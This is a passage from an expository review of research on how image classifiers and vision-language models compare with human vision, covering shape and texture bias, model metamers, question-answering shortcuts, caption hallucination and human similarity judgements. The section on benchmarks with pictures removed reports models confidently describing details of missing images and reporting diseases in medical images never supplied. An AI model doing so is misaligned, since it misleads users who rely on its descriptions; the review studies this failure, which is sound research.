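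| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A network that used only texture would lose little accuracy when the squares were shuffled, because each square keeps its texture. ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy, so it must have depended heavily on local shape. But Hermann and colleagues cite older work in which networks classified scrambled images well even though people could hardly recognise them, so the result may depend on the scrambling method.

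The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, and both are ImageNet classifiers. Longer training on more varied pictures was enough to raise the score with 36 shuffled squares from 28% to 62%. DeiT, a transformer trained to classify, came within a few points of people, and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came slightly closer. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with damaged pictures, because modern training often blanks out parts of an image, which resembles shuffling. EfficientNet, however, did no better than the basic ResNet-50 when local shape was disrupted.

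The features a classifier needs also depend on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the same basic way on medical and satellite images. Colour mattered more for most of the medical collections, and texture mattered more for the satellite images, where a field or a residential area appears mostly as texture.

### The same photographs with another objective

Hermann and colleagues came closer to testing whether the task is the cause. They trained networks on ImageNet pictures with several objectives, only one of which used the labels. Another was to identify how far a picture had been rotated. In a third, called SimCLR, the network had to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph. They then froze most of each network, trained a new final part to assign the usual labels, and ran the cue-conflict test on each network.

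Altering the training pictures reduced ResNet-50's preference for texture more than changing the training objective did. The network chose shape 22% of the time when trained on labels, 32% when trained on rotation and 37% when trained with SimCLR. But SimCLR also involves heavy *augmentation*, which means altering the training pictures, here by cropping them at random, distorting their colours and blurring them. When Hermann and colleagues applied the same augmentation to training on labels, the network chose shape 40% of the time.

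Random cropping, a common kind of augmentation, makes classifiers rely more on texture. A crop can contain as little as 8% of the original picture, so a crop of a dog may show plenty of fur but no outline. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape choices from 20% to 28%. Shape choices reached 62% with colour distortion, blur, noise, less severe crops and longer training, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77% to 71%. Texture is useful for predicting ImageNet's labels, perhaps because many breeds of dog have similar shapes and differ mainly in their coats.

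The networks also held information about shape that they did not use. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the shape category of the cue-conflict images from activations in a late stage of ResNet-50. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. For AlexNet, they reached 78% and did better on shape than on texture. Accuracy for shape fell in the layers closest to the output, which suggests that these networks discard much of this information only at the end. A test based on a classifier's answers can therefore underestimate the information in its representation.

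These comparisons are better evidence about the effect of labels than about the effect of task generality. Detecting rotation is also a classification task, with only four possible answers, and none of the objectives required the networks to answer varied questions about a scene.

### Broader and finer labels

Another comparison is between networks trained on the same pictures with different labels. ImageNet's labels do not indicate that a poodle and a terrier are both dogs, or that dogs and cows are both mammals. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* reported in 2016 that the representations in such networks matched people's perception of shape well but reflected broad categories much less.

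Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained a small convolutional network on pictures from 30 everyday categories, such as dog, banana and van, which belonged to 10 broader categories, such as mammal, fruit and vehicle. One copy of the network learned only the everyday labels and another only the broad ones. Two more copies learned both, in opposite orders. The copy that learned the broad labels before the everyday ones was the best at recognising pictures after the researchers had shifted, rotated, darkened or blurred them, or added noise. It also best predicted people's similarity judgements and brain activity.

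The two copies trained with two sets of labels learned the same tasks from the same pictures, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference between them. Learning broad distinctions first may lead a network to learn features that many kinds of object share, which it can then refine. The order of the pictures can matter too. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, networks whose first phase of training included blurred pictures later made the largest gains in classifying ImageNet pictures, with both everyday and finer labels.

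The copy trained on only 10 broad labels also kept many distinctions that its task didn't require. A linear probe of this copy identified which of the 30 everyday categories a picture belonged to with 80% accuracy, compared with 87% for the copy trained on those 30 categories. If it had kept only the broad category, the probe could have been right only about a third of the time. The network therefore kept much more than it needed, unlike a system in the eight-state world that answers the cow question and discards everything else.

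More labels don't necessarily make a network more human-like. In earlier work that Ahn and colleagues describe, networks predicted people's similarity judgements better after training on everyday labels than after training on finer ones alone, even though the finer labels distinguish more categories. A classifier trained to tell 120 breeds of dog apart needs more information about dogs than most people have, and may organise it differently. Everyday labels bring a network closer to people partly because people already use those categories, which is a small example of the human-data confound.

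### Patterns that people cannot see

Classifiers also use features much stranger than texture. An *adversarial example* is a picture altered very slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, in a way calculated to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations exploit *non-robust features* rather than random faults in the network. Non-robust features are real patterns in the data that predict the category very well, but people can't make sense of them and tiny changes can disrupt them.

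The argument rests on a training set whose labels look random to a person. Each picture is altered imperceptibly until a trained network assigns it to a randomly chosen category, and is then labeled with that category. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered until the network classifies it as a cat, then labeled "cat". A new network trained from scratch on this set still learns to classify ordinary pictures correctly. It could not do so if the alterations were only faults of the first network, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target categories.

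*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a harder version in which the visible features are misleading. For example, if every altered picture of a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned to rely on the dog's visible shape would misclassify real dogs. Networks trained on such a set can still classify ordinary pictures, so they must have learned from the invisible patterns. The paper also argues that some adversarial examples don't use these patterns and instead exploit blind spots of one particular trained network.

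The relabelled sets are good evidence that networks can share features that people don't share, because the second network learned from patterns the first already used. But they don't show that training on a narrow task causes this. Training on labels rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Training on questions would reward many of the same patterns, since any pattern that reveals a cat also helps answer questions such as what the animal is.

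### Noise that a network takes for a picture

Adversarial examples change a network's answer while leaving the picture almost the same to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the reverse, pictures that differ greatly but that the network treats as the same. They recorded a network's activity at one stage for a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of random noise in thousands of small steps until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. The result is a *model metamer*. In an ordinary layered network, all later stages then match as well, so the network gives both images the same label.

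If a network ignored only the kinds of differences that people ignore when recognising things, such as changes in lighting or pose, people should be able to recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this with 16 categories and ten networks trained to recognise objects, five of them on larger datasets than the standard ImageNet. People recognised metamers from the early stages but did little better than guessing on metamers from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

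Labels did not cause the problem, because it also appeared in networks trained without them. When Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with four such networks, including SimCLR, people again recognised metamers from the final stages about as often as they would by guessing. Training on ImageNet pictures with the textures of paintings made no difference either, so a preference for texture does not explain the problem. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly, made metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural pictures.

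Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. The metamers they did recognise were mostly ones that people also recognised, so much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network. Adversarial training on the same labels made the ResNet-50's metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks. This increased both convergence between networks and human-likeness without making the task more general.

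Feather and colleagues suggest that training on several tasks might help, because a network that had to report an object's pose as well as its identity could keep both in separate directions instead of discarding the pose. They didn't test this. Broader training might also improve the score just by making a network keep more information, without making its organisation any more human. A network that passed its input along unchanged would score perfectly, and so would Wentworth's encrypting system, since no other picture would produce the same encrypted activity.

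### Whether stronger classifiers are more human-like

For years, classifiers seemed to become more human-like as they became more accurate. Linsley and colleagues argue that this trend has stopped and in some respects reversed. They had created an online game to find out which parts of a picture people use, in which players highlight the regions that help a network recognise the object. They compared these regions with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training matched best, capturing about half of the variation in what players highlighted. More accurate networks matched much less well. Beyond a certain accuracy, networks also became worse at predicting activity in monkeys' visual areas.

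Newer classifiers may be closer to people in how well they cope with damaged images, but further from them in which parts of an image they use. This would explain the apparent conflict between these results and those of Burgert and colleagues, who measured the first and found that newer networks came closer to people. A network that has learned to use the background as well as the object has more information left when the picture is shuffled, so its accuracy may hold up as well as a person's, but it would also depend on regions that people ignore.

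Linsley and colleagues included networks in their comparison that had first trained on much larger collections of pictures, or on pictures with text. Training data and methods partly predicted how closely a network matched people among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that broader training is enough to make a network human-like. However, every network finished its training on ImageNet labels, which may have undone some of the effects of the earlier training.

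One remedy that worked came from Linsley and colleagues, who penalised networks during training for relying on different parts of a picture from the ones people had highlighted. This made the networks more like people in the features they used and in how they responded to adversarial examples. The penalty added a second requirement to classifying pictures correctly, but that requirement was based entirely on human data, so the improvement doesn't show that training on more general tasks would have the same effect on its own.

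### Narrow tasks or limited pictures

Training data and augmentation explain much of the original evidence against classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's preference for shape by changing only the training images, and in Hermann and colleagues' experiments augmentation had a larger effect than the training objective. Data and augmentation explain less about metamers, which remained unrecognisable when models were trained on larger collections of images or without texture cues. Linsley and colleagues' finding is also hard to explain this way, because the most accurate classifiers often had the most data.

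Limited pictures and narrow tasks overlap as explanations for shortcuts, because Huh and colleagues' constraint argument applies to training examples as well as tasks. A shortcut persists when nothing in training separates it from the intended feature. Photographs of cows on beaches would separate cows from grass, and so would asking what the cow is standing on. With enough varied pictures, a narrow classifier can stop using a particular shortcut without representing anything else about the scene. Asking about the ground pushes the network to represent the cow and the grass separately, but only if the answer isn't "grass" for nearly every training picture.

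## Training on question answering and image description

In about 2015, researchers began to train networks on large collections of questions about photographs. This let them test whether a more general task removes shortcuts such as relying on grass. At first, the new task mostly replaced the old shortcuts with new ones. People tend to ask predictable questions, so a network that has learned the usual answers needs the picture much less often.

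### Answers without a photograph

Agrawal and colleagues released several simple systems with their dataset of questions. The best one summarised each photograph using a network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Another network summarised the question, and a small classifier combined the two summaries to choose one of the 1,000 most common answers. An answer counted as fully correct if at least three of ten people had given it.

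This system scored 58% with the photograph and 50% without it. People scored 83% with the photograph but only 41% without it. The system did better than people without the photograph because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset, while people had only common sense to go on. For questions that began with "How many", adding the photograph lowered the system's accuracy from 44% to 40%.

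*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that the answers were predictable. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began with "How many". People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower only if the photograph showed one. A program that said "yes" to every question beginning with "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions.

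Goyal and colleagues therefore asked workers to find, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. If the man on the beach has a red hat, the new photograph might show a man in a blue one. The workers chose from 24 similar photographs. They found nothing suitable for 22% of the questions, often because the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. The rebalanced dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of pictures and questions.

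Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, went further and made the usual answers misleading. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, and put each whole group in either the training data or the test data. The most common answer to "What color is the" might then be "white" in training and "black" in the test, although both used the same kind of photographs. They called this version VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

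| System | Original training and test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training and test | Changed answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| Simple system with the photograph | 54% | 48% | 52% | 20% |
| Winner of the 2016 competition | 60% | 54% | 59% | 36% |

On the balanced data, the competition winner's lead over the question-only system grew from 12 points to 16, so the photograph mattered somewhat more. The lead was 15 points when the balanced training set was no larger than the original one. Changing the answer frequencies lowered the winner's score by 23 points. It then got only 41% of the yes-or-no questions right, which is worse than random guessing.

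VQA-CP is a harsh test, because it is reasonable for a network to expect "white" when that was the common answer in training. A network could represent a black dog accurately and still answer "white" if its last stage gave too much weight to how often each answer had occurred. The test shows what the answers depend on, but it doesn't show that the colour is missing from the network's activity. In the simplest of these systems, training on questions could not improve the representation of the photographs, because the researchers kept the image network as ImageNet training had left it and trained only the later parts on the questions.

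### Objects that captions add

Captioning systems of the same period had a similar weakness. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the system, mentioned an object that was not in the photograph. They checked for 80 common kinds of object. One system described a woman on the phone as sitting on a bench when there was no bench, and another caption, for a photograph of a plate of broccoli, mentioned a fork that was not there.

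They then compared these errors with the predictions of two other networks, one that saw only the photograph and one that saw only the earlier words of the caption. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make the same errors as the word-predicting network. For example, "fork" is a likely word after "A plate of food with broccoli and a", even if the photograph shows no fork. The errors also became more common when the test combined objects that had never appeared together in training. The share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for a system called TopDown, and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler system.

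Training a model to write better captions could make it mention absent objects more often. CIDEr, a standard score, measures how closely a caption resembles those people wrote for the same photograph. Training TopDown to maximise this score raised it from 108 to 117, but the share of captions with an absent object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Mentioning a bench that isn't there lowers the score only slightly if the rest of the caption matches.

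### How an open task becomes narrow

*Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, called the task AI-complete "in its ultimate form", with free-form questions about an open world. A dataset contains only a sample of those questions, and training rewards a network only for what the sample requires. The amount that a network can gain from looking at the picture has a limit:

I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) ≤ H(*A* | *Q*)

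Here *Q* is the question, *V* the picture and *A* the answer. The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the answer, or how uncertain it is to someone who knows only the question. The left-hand side is how much of that uncertainty the picture can remove.

Suppose the question is what the cow is standing on. If the answer is "grass" for 95% of the training pictures and "sand" for the rest, the answer's entropy is only 0.29 bits. If five surfaces are equally common, the same question has an answer entropy of 2.32 bits, so the picture can provide about eight times as much information about the answer. Rebalancing the original dataset raised the average entropy of its answers by 56%, so Goyal and colleagues expected the pictures to matter more.

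In the counting argument, a network had to be right in all eight states, so each new question ruled out encodings even if its answer rarely varied. Real training allows rare errors, and a distinction that changes one answer in a thousand has little influence on what the network learns. Whether a question-answering task is general therefore depends on which facts about the pictures change the correct answers and how often, so a list of the questions is not enough to judge it.

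### Matching captions and writing them

The training objective also affects how much of a caption matters. CLIP, the network that performed most like people on Burgert and colleagues' shuffled pictures, learned by *contrastive training*. One encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both encoders on large batches of pairs, often many thousands at a time, to make each picture's list more similar to its own caption's list than to any other caption's list in the batch.

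Suppose the caption of the beach photograph is "a man in a red hat walks behind a brown cow". Most of the other captions in the batch will be about kitchens, weddings and football matches, so a caption that contains "hat" and "cow" is almost certainly the right one. The encoders would need to represent who is behind whom, or which thing is red, only if the batch also contained a caption like "a man in a brown hat walks behind a red cow". An encoder that ignored word order could then only guess between the two captions, which would add one bit to its loss. If such a caption appeared for one picture in 10,000, ignoring word order would add 0.0001 bits to the average loss.

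A captioning network has to predict the words of a caption. After "a man in a", it has to predict whether the next word is "red" or "brown", even if the data contains no similar caption with the other colour. Colours and relations therefore affect its training each time a caption mentions them.

*Winoground* (2022) tests whether models notice such differences. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order. To pass an item, a model must pick the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. A model that scored the pairs at random would pass one item in six. On a small subset with pictures from the same series, people passed 91% of the items, the model VinVL passed 13%, and CLIP passed none. Later papers, including *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), have used the benchmark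 to test other models. Some failures have causes other than ignoring word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual wording.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced another test, ARO, in which a model has to pick a picture's true caption over altered versions. The alterations change which attribute belongs to which object, how the objects are related, or the order of the words.

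In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained contrastive and captioning networks on the same billion pairs of web pictures and texts, matching network size and computing power to make the comparison fair. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of network on ARO and on SugarCrepe, a later test of the same type. The last column is for a captioning network that never received pictures.

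| Test | Contrastive | Captioning | Captioning without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO: attributes | 53% | 89% | 84% |
| ARO: relations | 40% | 87% | 86% |
| ARO: word order | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| SugarCrepe: something replaced | 82% | 88% | No better than guessing |
| SugarCrepe: two things swapped | 63% | 84% | No better than guessing |
| SugarCrepe: something added | 82% | 99% | No better than guessing |

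ARO is weak evidence for captioning, even though captioning wins by a huge margin, because a network that has seen no pictures does almost as well. Many of the false captions are unlikely sentences, which a network that predicts words can reject without using the picture. SugarCrepe avoids this problem, so its results are better evidence. There, captioning still has a large advantage when the false caption swaps two things, and it gets nearly every case right when the false caption adds a plausible detail. A contrastive network many times larger, trained by others, got only 69% of the swapped captions right.

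These tests involve the text part of each network as well as the image encoder. Tschannen and colleagues also tested the encoders alone by freezing them and training a new network to answer questions from their output. The captioning encoder scored 68.3% on VQA v2 and the contrastive one 66.7%. On ImageNet classification, they scored 81.3% and 81.4%. (These figures are for a variant of captioning in which the network often has to predict all the words at once, without seeing the earlier ones.) Most of the difference on SugarCrepe therefore probably comes from how the networks handle text. The captioning objective may have put somewhat more information about the scene into the encoder, but the encoders are much more alike than the table suggests.

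The comparison also depended on the probe. With a linear probe for ImageNet categories, the captioning encoders did worse than the contrastive ones, but the gap almost vanished when the probe could learn which parts of the picture to use. Contrastive training uses a linear step to compare pictures with captions, so it may push the encoder towards a format that suits linear probes.

### Remembering a room

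In an experiment with simulated agents, contrastive training lost much more information. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale et al., 2020) placed agents in a virtual L-shaped room with coloured objects such as chairs, teddies and glasses. An agent saw the room only from its own position and earned a point for each object it visited. Some agents also had to predict what they would see next. Contrastive training required an agent to distinguish its actual future view from views in other episodes, while generative training required it to predict the future view pixel by pixel.

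After each 30-second episode, Das and colleagues gave a separate network the agent's internal state and a question in English. They trained this network to answer but did not let its training change the agent, so the network could use only what the agent already remembered. For comparison, they also trained an agent directly on the questions.

| Agent | All questions | Shape of the object of a given colour | Colour of one object near another | Number of objects of a given kind |
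|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (question only) | 29% | 4% | 9% | 24% |
| Exploration only | 31% | 4% | 9% | 34% |
| Contrastive prediction | 32% | 6% | 10% | 39% |
| Generative prediction | 60% | 72% | 59% | 39% |
| Trained on the questions | 63% | 96% | 72% | 45% |

All the agents that could see learned to visit the objects, so they had seen what they needed to answer the questions. The agents that only explored retained almost none of that information, and using a more powerful question-answering network did not help. Generative prediction was enough to make an agent remember which objects were where. That agent scored only three points lower overall than the agent trained on the questions, although the gap was much wider for some types of question.

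This is good evidence for the information claim, but it also shows that the breadth of a task is different from the number of questions in it. Predicting pixels is a single objective, yet an agent that may turn around at any moment has to keep track of what is behind it. The agent probably needs only a few clues to tell its own future view from views in other rooms, for much the same reason that CLIP can identify the right caption from two of its words. The agent also had to store its knowledge before the question arrived, as the counting argument requires.

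The question-answering network could also identify combinations of colour and shape that were absent from its training questions, though less accurately than familiar ones. For example, it might be trained on questions about blue cars and green tables, then tested on a blue table. The agent's state therefore seems to keep colour and shape at least partly separate, which the agent learned to do without any human language. But Das and colleagues asked only about objects and colours that people have names for, so they could not have detected any other way the agent divided up the room.

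### Shape and texture with a language model attached

Many recent systems, called *vision-language models*, connect an image encoder to a large language model. They can discuss a picture in ordinary sentences, so their task is much more open than a classifier's. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on Geirhos and colleagues' images in which shape and texture conflict, such as the cat with elephant skin. They asked the models either to choose one of 16 categories or to describe the image briefly.

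On average, the models went by shape 62% of the time when choosing a category and 64% when describing the image, compared with 22% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 96% for people. A CLIP encoder of the kind that many of these systems use already goes by shape about 60% of the time by itself, so the language model may account for little of the improvement over the ResNet-50. Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of 11 systems with its own encoder and found that the system's preference for shape ranged from 9.5% lower to 7.4% higher. Only four of these differences were statistically significant, two in each direction.

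Adding a language interface therefore did not consistently make the systems more human-like on this measure. The larger change was between the ResNet-50 and CLIP, before a language model was added. CLIP differs from the ResNet-50 in design, training data and objective, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the change. Most of the systems also kept their encoder frozen, so learning to converse about pictures could not have changed the encoder.

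The encoders passed on both shape and texture information. Gavrikov and colleagues could lower the share of shape choices to 49% or raise it to 72% by changing only the wording of the request, with little effect on accuracy. In the models whose confidence they could examine, the language model usually assigned almost all its confidence to one cue and gave little weight to the other. Instructions also change people's choices. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to ignore shape and name the texture, the share of shape choices fell to about 70%.

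Language may have more influence if it helps to train the encoder. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), image networks trained with language guidance relied much less on texture than standard networks did, on a small version of ImageNet with conflicting cues.

### Benchmarks with the pictures removed

Some of the early failures have largely disappeared. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, 66 ordinary pictures of familiar things such as animals, flags and chessboards. The models identified everything and got every count right, whereas the systems of 2015 had answered fewer than half of the "How many" questions correctly. Leading questions have also become less of a problem. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 81% on yes-or-no questions about pictures that contradict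 common sense, such as whether the mouse is smaller than the cat in a picture where the mouse is larger.

Vision-language models also have trouble counting. Vo and colleagues cite work by Xu and others (2025) in which the models counted objects in everyday scenes correctly only 20% to 48% of the time. Models generally do worse with larger numbers of objects. Researchers are also still studying captions that mention objects absent from the image. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses Rohrbach and colleagues' measure of this error, but on long, detailed descriptions instead of single sentences.

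Models can also still answer many questions without the picture. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. When the researchers removed the pictures and videos without telling the models, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. If the question-only system's accuracy is used to estimate how earlier systems would have done without photographs, the best system of 2015 would have kept 87% of its accuracy, and the 2016 competition winner would have kept 73% on the balanced data.

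Part of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. On a test with four options, a model that scored 80% with the pictures would score about 25% by choosing at random, which is 31% of its original accuracy. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, and the models did better when the researchers mentioned the dataset's name. Some medical questions come with a description of the patient, which may be enough for a good diagnosis. But the effect also appeared on questions purely about what an image shows.

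The models rarely pointed out that the pictures were missing. On questions from 20 fields, they confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they hadn't supplied, it reported diseases more often than normal results. GPT-5.1 did much worse when they told it that there was no picture and asked it to guess than when they didn't tell it. Researchers often use such guesses to find questions that can be answered without a picture, so they would miss many of these questions.

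Asadi and colleagues also trained a fairly small, text-only language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Patterns in the wording were enough to answer the questions, even though they appear to require a detailed understanding of the chest. Training on them would therefore do little to make a network represent a lung.

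A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, then tests whether a probe of the model's internal activity can identify the answers that probably didn't depend on the image. Another way to check is to alter the picture so that the usual answer is wrong.

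### Five-legged dogs

Vo and colleagues edited pictures of 91 kinds of animal to add a leg, then asked the same five models how many legs each animal had. The models were right for 1% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals. The researchers also added stripes to well-known logos, removed pieces from chessboards and changed the number of rows on game boards. Across all seven types of picture, average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of the answers gave what is normally true, such as four legs for a dog.

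In many cases the models could probably have detected the change. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, although the altered object was the same with or without it. Letting the models reason for longer raised accuracy on some of the questions to about 40%, but accuracy fell again when they reasoned for longer still. Printing the name of the subject on the picture, such as the brand of a shoe, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which suggests that knowledge from text was partly responsible for the errors.

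Text can't explain all of the errors. The researchers invented grids of dice-like cells in which the number of dots increased regularly towards the centre. When one cell broke the pattern, the models often gave the number that would have fit it. The models had no earlier knowledge of these grids, so they must have taken the expectation from the picture itself.

Any good model of the world would include the fact that dogs have four legs. These systems learned that from broad training, but they used it even when the question was about one particular dog. General knowledge about the world is different from a representation of the scene in front of the camera, and training on ordinary pictures does little to separate the two because ordinary dogs do have four legs. Older systems that answered "2" to "How many" questions had the same problem, except that their expectation came from a single dataset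 instead of vast amounts of text and pictures. All five models now have successors, which may do better.

The optical illusions in the same benchmark allow a rough comparison with human vision. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size to people because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues used original illusions for half of the illusion pictures and altered the other half so that the textbook answer was wrong, for example by making the two circles really differ in size. The models strongly favoured the textbook answers and scored no better than chance. A system that always gave the textbook answer would be right only on the original illusions, which are the pictures that people tend to misjudge.

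## Comparisons with human similarity judgements

The odd-one-out task allows a much broader comparison between models and people than illusions, which cover only a few unusual pictures. Most studies of this kind use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, such as abacuses, beetles and bison. Its creators first collected 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from online workers and later expanded this to 4.7 million, from 12,340 people.

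Some triplets are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra. People disagree about others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure the disagreement, the researchers gave each of 1,000 triplets to 25 people. From the responses, they estimated that a model could score at most about 67%.

The third object also affects which two seem alike. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object were a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it were wine, which has more in common with milk than a tomato does.

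### From activity to a choice

Suppose a network has two units, one for animals and one for things found on beaches. With invented numbers, its activity is (3, 0) for a cow, (3, 4) for a seagull and (0, 1) for a deckchair. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two representations by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the cow and the seagull, this gives 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.60. The table also shows what happens if the beach unit's output is halved.

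| Pair | Similarity (invented) | With the beach unit halved |
|---|---|---|
| Cow and seagull | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Seagull and deckchair | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cow and deckchair | 0 | 0 |
| Odd one out | Cow | Deckchair |

Halving one unit changes the network's choice from the cow to the deckchair, which a human would probably choose, even though the network still holds exactly the same information.

Researchers often report two scores for how well a network's representation matches human similarity judgements. The unfitted score uses the representation as it is. For the fitted score, they fit a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink and mix the network's units, to people's choices about some of the objects, then test it on other objects. The fitted score shows how human-like the representation can become with only a linear transformation. Because the fitting uses human judgements, the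 unfitted score is better evidence of what the original training produced.

### Labels, captions and three billion pictures

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports these scores for dozens of vision networks. The table shows a selection.

| Network | Training | As it is | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Detecting rotation | 40% | 51% |
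| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 47% | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 51% | 56% |
| CLIP (a large version) | Pictures with text | 47% | 61% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 30,000 labels on three billion pictures | 54% | 61% |

Better classifiers were not reliably more human-like. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the score before fitting was only 0.10, and neither a network's design nor its size had a noticeable effect. After fitting, AlexNet, an old and weak classifier, scored 54%, while EfficientNet B7, one of the strongest classifiers trained only on ImageNet, scored 52%.

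The training objective had a larger effect, even when the task stayed the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures and labels but with different formulas for penalising errors. The networks' unfitted scores ranged from 46% to at least 53%, though the networks that scored 46% and 53% were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Networks can therefore differ in training objective without differing in how general their task is.

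The ranking of the three ResNet-50s in the table also depends on the measure. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on rotation or with SimCLR relied on shape more than networks trained on labels did, which made them more human-like. On similarity judgements, the network trained on labels had the best unfitted score of the three.

Training on pictures with text gave no consistent advantage before fitting. After fitting, all the image-text networks scored 60% to 61%, compared with 48% to 57% for networks trained on the usual ImageNet labels. So CLIP encodes more of what people use to judge similarity, but other features seem to have too much influence on its choices before fitting, much as the beach unit did in the toy network.

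ViT-G/14 was trained only to classify images, yet it matched human similarity judgements as well as the networks trained on captions did. This counts against the idea that open-ended tasks are responsible for the closer match. ViT-G/14 was trained with about 30 times as many labels as ImageNet has, and on far more pictures, so enough variety in pictures and labels may have much the same effect as captions.

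A longer list of labels did not always help, however. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks trained on the usual ImageNet labels with networks trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 labels. With the longer list, the fitted score rose from 50% to 56% for one transformer design and from 48% to 57% for a smaller one, but stayed at 51% for a larger one.

More data of the same kind may not close the remaining gap either. The image-text networks were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures, but their fitted scores were nearly the same. A statistical model built directly from people's choices reached 64%, so the choices contain some information that the networks did not capture.

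Agreement also varied by subject. The networks represented food and animals well, but people's groupings of sports equipment and royal objects were harder to recover, especially from networks trained on ImageNet. People group a racket with a helmet more because of how they are used than how they look. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that machines will match people less well on concepts that involve actions. However, the image-text networks and ViT-G/14 did much better than the others on sport.

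### Broad and fine distinctions

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that three objects chosen at random from THINGS usually have little in common, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories. A model could do well on such triplets without representing the differences between two kinds of dog the way people do.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tests broad and fine distinctions separately, using triplets of pictures in a dataset called Levels, collected from 473 people. Broad triplets show three very different things, fine triplets show three members of one category, and boundary triplets show two members of one category and one of another. The table compares several vision networks with people, before and after the researchers trained the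 networks further to match human judgements.

| Triplets | Networks before | One person against the majority | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | Up to 94% | 89% | Up to 93% |

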